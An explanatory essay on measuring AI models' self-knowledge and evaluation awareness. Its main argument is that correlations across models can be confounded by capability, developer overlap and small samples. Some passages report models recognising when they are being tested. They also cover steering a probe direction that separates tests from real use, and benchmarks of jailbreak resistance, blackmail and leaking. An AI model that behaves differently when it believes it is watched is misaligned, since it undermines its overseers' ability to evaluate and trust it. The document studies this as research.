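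Another model then read each version's answers to test questions and looked for any sign, even an ambiguous one, that it had recognised a test:

| Version | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After example conversations | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

These signs became several times more common after the example conversations but were still rare. They also correlated only weakly with the probe's results on the same prompts, with a correlation of at most 0.19 across the six models in the main experiment.

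Chat training has a much larger effect on how models describe themselves. *As a Language Model* compared eight small base models with their chat-trained versions on questions such as what it feels like to be the model. The base models gave disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 12% of their answers, and the chat-trained models did so in 53%. That figure fell to 36% when the researchers left out the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. About two fifths of the increase therefore came from the prompt's format rather than from changes to the weights.

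A disclaimer of this kind could easily be a stock answer. AwarenessBench includes a group of questions such as whether the model needs to eat three meals a day. Models answered about 81% of these correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Li, Xu and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the high score. Correct answers to such questions would rarely help a model plan its work.

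*Who Put the I in AI?* studied small models, with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the usual denial of being conscious was almost absent from their pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for chat training. Learning this answer did not make the models apply it elsewhere. When the researchers asked a chat-trained model to write its own diary, it typically described a human's day. It was able to write an AI's diary, and did so in 12 of 25 attempts when asked to write as a fictional AI.

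## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

Suppose a study tests 20 models and finds that those with higher self-knowledge scores also complete more tasks. This correlation doesn't show that self-knowledge helps or that withholding it would hurt, because the researchers did not change any model's self-knowledge. The models also differ in size, developer, age and training, any of which could produce the same correlation.

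### Why the scores might rise together

Self-knowledge scores may correlate with task scores across models because self-knowledge helps with tasks. For example, an agent that recognises a hopeless task can drop it and save its budget for others. But general capability could also raise both scores, since a larger model trained on more text will answer more questions correctly on most subjects, including itself, and will also complete more tasks. Capability would then be a confounder, and the correlation could be just as strong if self-knowledge were useless.

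The self-knowledge test and the task test may also share content. AwarenessBench tests two of its abilities with questions from GPQA, and Li, Xu and colleagues compare its overall score with GPQA results. In Li, Yue and colleagues' test of tool use, failing to call a necessary tool usually lowers both scores.

Training can improve a model's self-knowledge score and its task score at once. Practice on long tasks might teach a model to use its tools better and, separately, to predict when it will run out of budget. A model may also have seen the tests before. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that a model that recognises a public benchmark may simply have memorised it. Such a model would seem aware of being tested and would also do well on the benchmark.

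Finally, a study may count related models as independent. Models from one developer share data and methods, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated models. Suppose 20 models come equally from four developers, and 80% of the variation in each score is between developers. If the two scores are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them will vary by chance about as much as it would with

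20 / (1 + 4 · 0.8 · 0.8) ≈ 5.6

independent models. One developer that happens to be good at both tests could create most of the correlation.

### Measuring capability with one number

Researchers have to measure capability before they can test whether it explains a correlation. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured capability to find out whether tests of AI safety measure anything beyond it. The same method would work for tests of self-knowledge.

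The researchers began with a table of each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

Next, they calculated the table's first principal component. This is the set of weights, one for each benchmark, that spreads the models' weighted totals as far apart as possible. A model's total is its capability score:

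capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights were all equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat scored −7.56.

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark scores among 26 chat models, and 78.3% among 27 base models. The share is high because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Among the chat models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.675. Twelve benchmarks that all correlated at exactly that level would give a share of 70.2%, compared with about 8% for 12 unrelated benchmarks and a very large number of models.

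The last step was to rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, on which more capable models tended to do worse.

Across the chat models, the correlation between better calibration and MMLU accuracy depended heavily on how calibration was measured. It was 0.955 using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Using RMS calibration error, which compares confidence with the actual success rate at that confidence, the correlation was only 0.20.

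The Brier score follows accuracy so closely because it partly measures accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident has a score of 0.24. Lower is better, yet both models are perfectly calibrated. If a study used this score to measure self-knowledge, measured self-knowledge would improve with task performance even if every model were equally well calibrated.

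In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In one analysis, they predicted how similarly two benchmarks would rank the models, based on whether the benchmarks covered the same concept and whether they used the same scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 versus 0.138). A multiple-choice test of self-knowledge might therefore correlate with a multiple-choice exam partly because some models handle that format better.

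*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used 134 models to examine whether eight safety benchmarks measure the same thing. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%. The study did not look at self-knowledge directly, but if self-knowledge also consists of several abilities, one overall score could hide the ability that matters for a task.

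### Subtracting capability

With a capability score for each model, researchers can ask whether self-knowledge and performance still correlate among equally capable models. The usual tool is the partial correlation. If S is self-knowledge, P is task performance and C is capability, it is

r(SP given C) = [r(SP) − r(SC) · r(PC)] / √[(1 − r(SC)²) · (1 − r(PC)²)].

Suppose self-knowledge and performance correlate at 0.7, while capability correlates at 0.8 with self-knowledge and 0.9 with performance. Then

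r(SP given C) = (0.7 − 0.8 · 0.9) / √(0.36 · 0.19) = −0.02 / 0.262 ≈ −0.08.

Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72. The observed 0.7 is slightly lower, so no positive correlation remains after accounting for capability. The denominator rescales the difference because capability leaves only 36% of the variation in self-knowledge and 19% of the variation in performance unexplained.

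Another way to get the same answer is to predict each score from capability and then correlate the prediction errors. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with ranks instead of raw scores.

When capability explains so much of the variation, a small error in the raw correlation can change the partial correlation a lot. If the raw correlation were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.31 instead of −0.08. With 20 models, the 95% interval around −0.08 would run from about −0.5 to 0.4, even if the models were independent.

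Adjusting for general ability can greatly reduce the correlation between tasks. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 45 models on 13 tasks, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after this adjustment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adjusted for the number of parameters instead, and the average correlation between reasoning tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The smaller drop may be due to the different tasks, but size is also a crude measure of capability, since a new small model can outperform an old large one.

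An imperfect measure of capability removes only some of the confounding. Suppose capability fully explains the correlation of 0.72 in the example, but the capability score correlates with true capability at only 0.9. The measured correlations with capability would then be 0.72 for self-knowledge and 0.81 for performance, and the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0. The 0.09 that remained in the document study could easily have the same cause, because that study measured general ability by the average score on the other tasks. If 13 tasks had only general ability in common and every pair correlated at 0.66, controlling for the average of the other 11 would still leave a partial correlation of about 0.08 between any two.

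### When the adjustment hides a real effect

Subtracting capability makes sense if capability is a cause of both scores. But self-knowledge might help make a model capable. A model that knows its limits may plan better and score higher on many benchmarks, which would make it appear more capable.

Suppose self-knowledge raises capability, with a correlation of 0.8, and capability raises task performance, with a correlation of 0.9. Self-knowledge and performance would then correlate at 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72, and their partial correlation controlling for capability would be 0. We would see the same numbers if capability raised both self-knowledge and performance, and self-knowledge had no effect. We therefore can't tell from these three correlations whether removing self-knowledge would badly hurt performance, as in the first case, or make no difference, as in the second.

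Which case is more plausible depends partly on the benchmarks behind the capability score. Ren and colleagues mostly used exam questions, mathematics problems and sentence completion. Self-knowledge can do little to raise scores on these benchmarks because they don't penalize wrong guesses, so adjusting for the scores should not remove much of a real benefit. But the benchmarks also miss some of the skills that agents need. Wang and colleagues say that their own measure, which combined MMLU and GPQA, did not cover planning or tool use. Differences in those skills could still produce a correlation after the adjustment.

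A capability score built from agent benchmarks would cover planning and tool use, but some agents do badly on those benchmarks because they misjudge their budgets. Adjusting for such a score would remove some of the benefit the study is trying to measure. Researchers could report one estimate adjusted for exam scores and another adjusted for agent benchmarks. The first would probably overstate the effect of self-knowledge, and the second would probably understate it.

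### Seven models, then eighteen

Wang and colleagues' audit shows that a correlation across a small panel of models can be misleading. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and decides which are unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but it was +0.02 among 18 models.

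The early result was not unusual for a sample of seven models. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Two unrelated scores would produce correlations that strong about as often.

Even for the larger panel, the correlation depended heavily on which developers the panel included. Leaving out one developer at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. The correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU scores, which bears more directly on whether better judgement comes with capability, was 0.85 among the first nine models and only 0.16 among 20.

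A standard formula shows how uncertain a correlation is. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points. Take the correlation of 0.35 that Lin and colleagues report between task success and budget estimates, which their published table can support with only 15 points. Here z is 0.365 and the standard error is 1/√12 ≈ 0.289. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.20 to 0.93, and converting back gives correlations from −0.20 to 0.73. The data are therefore consistent with no relation or with a fairly strong one. It would take at least 32 independent points for a correlation of 0.35 to be distinguishable from zero, and these 15 are not independent, since they come from five models on three tasks.

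The same formula gives an interval from −0.94 to 0.22 for the audit's seven models, and from −0.45 to 0.48 for its larger panel of 18. The evidence for a trade-off therefore disappeared in the larger panel, but the interval is still too wide to show that the two scores are unrelated.

That limitation also applies to the audit's results on useful work. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks. After adjusting for capability, no safety score correlated with task success more strongly than 0.23 in either direction. But with 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62. A study of self-knowledge with a similar number of models could miss a benefit large enough to matter.

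One correlation in the audit survived the adjustment for capability. AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this overlap probably explains much of the correlation. Even a correlation that remains after adjusting for capability may therefore not mean that one ability helps the other.

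Accounting for related models also widens the interval for this correlation. Treating all 19 models as independent would give an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues instead drew whole developers at random, with all their models, and recalculated the correlation for each draw, which gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. Desai and colleagues used the same method with model families.

### Comparing base and chat models

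A base model and its chat-trained version have the same developer, size and pretraining data, so comparing them avoids some of these problems. But chat training changes many things at once. It teaches a model to follow instructions, answer in the requested format, refuse some requests and make stock statements about itself. A base model may fail both questions about itself and ordinary tasks because it writes more questions instead of an answer. Fixing this habit would raise both scores even if self-knowledge did nothing to improve task performance.

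Chat training can also improve one kind of self-knowledge and worsen another. Chat models score higher than base models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, but Ren and colleagues found that chat models' calibration error was 11.5% higher on average. Chat training can therefore appear to raise or lower self-knowledge, depending on the test.

Mixing base and chat models can create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose base models average 40 points on both a self-knowledge test and a task, and chat models average 60 on both. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated. In a panel with equal numbers of each, the scores will correlate at 0.5, because a model that scores high on one is probably a chat model, and chat models tend to score higher on the other.

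Nayan and colleagues checked for this when they compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across their open models. Only one of the 15 pairs had a statistically significant correlation: models that were better at telling tests from real use changed their responses less when the researchers varied the framing of harmful requests, for example by calling the situation hypothetical. The correlation was −0.79, or −0.77 after adjusting for size and −0.74 among chat-trained models alone, so neither size nor the mixture of base and chat models explains it. It could still reflect differences in how developers carry out safety training.

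Researchers can also follow one model through its training. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared versions of a model saved as it learned a task. It correlated the versions' scores on pairs of unfamiliar test sets, after subtracting what their scores on familiar data would predict. Comparing versions of one model removes differences between developers, but each stretch of training can still improve several skills at once. Successive versions are also very similar, so 50 saved versions provide far less evidence than 50 separate models.

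### What a correlation can rule out

Correlations are more useful for testing the claim that capability automatically brings self-knowledge. If that were true, scores for capability and self-knowledge should rank models in nearly the same order. A low correlation between reliable tests contradicts the claim, whatever the causal relationship. For example, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between accuracy and calibration, so more accurate chat models were not reliably better calibrated, at least in 2024. If that figure comes from all 26 chat models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.55, which is wide but well short of a near-perfect correlation.

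The tests do have to be reliable, because random error in either score weakens the correlation. A test's reliability is the correlation we would expect between its scores and the same models' scores on an equivalent version. Even if two abilities matched perfectly, we would expect their measured correlation to reach only the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing results from two halves of each test. Most of their tests reached at least 0.96, but one that measured blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios reached only 0.70. If one test had a reliability of 0.96 and the other 0.70, perfectly matched abilities would show a correlation of about 0.82. If both reliabilities were 0.5, the correlation would be 0.5, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the abilities are largely separate.

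A correlation can also support predictions when its cause is unknown. A company choosing between existing models could use a self-knowledge score to predict which will complete more tasks, if the correlation holds for similar models. The cause matters when someone wants to change what a model knows about itself.

### Changing one model at a time

To show that self-knowledge improves performance, researchers have to change that knowledge in a single model. They can do this by ablation for facts that fit in a prompt, such as the date. A model's knowledge of its own abilities is mostly in its weights, so changing it usually requires training the model or altering its internal activity directly.

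Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether it could still finish a task within its budget. Its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%, so training can greatly change this ability in one model. To find out whether the ability is useful, researchers could let the trained and untrained versions act on their judgements while they work. They would also need a third version, trained the same amount on another model's records. If that version improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice with budgets or from general knowledge of AI systems, rather than from knowledge of this particular model.

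Nayan and colleagues instead altered the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found a direction that separates tests from real use and pushed the activity along it at three layers. This changed the model's results on three tasks, while pushes in random directions did not. The signal therefore affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it. But the tasks measured how well the model recognised tests and how often it complied with harmful requests, so they did not test whether the signal helps with useful work.

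An experiment on whether self-knowledge is useful should include a control task where it is not expected to help, such as an exam that requires an answer to every question. If training raises the exam score as much as the scores on tasks where the model can decline or ask for help, the training has probably made the model more capable in general.
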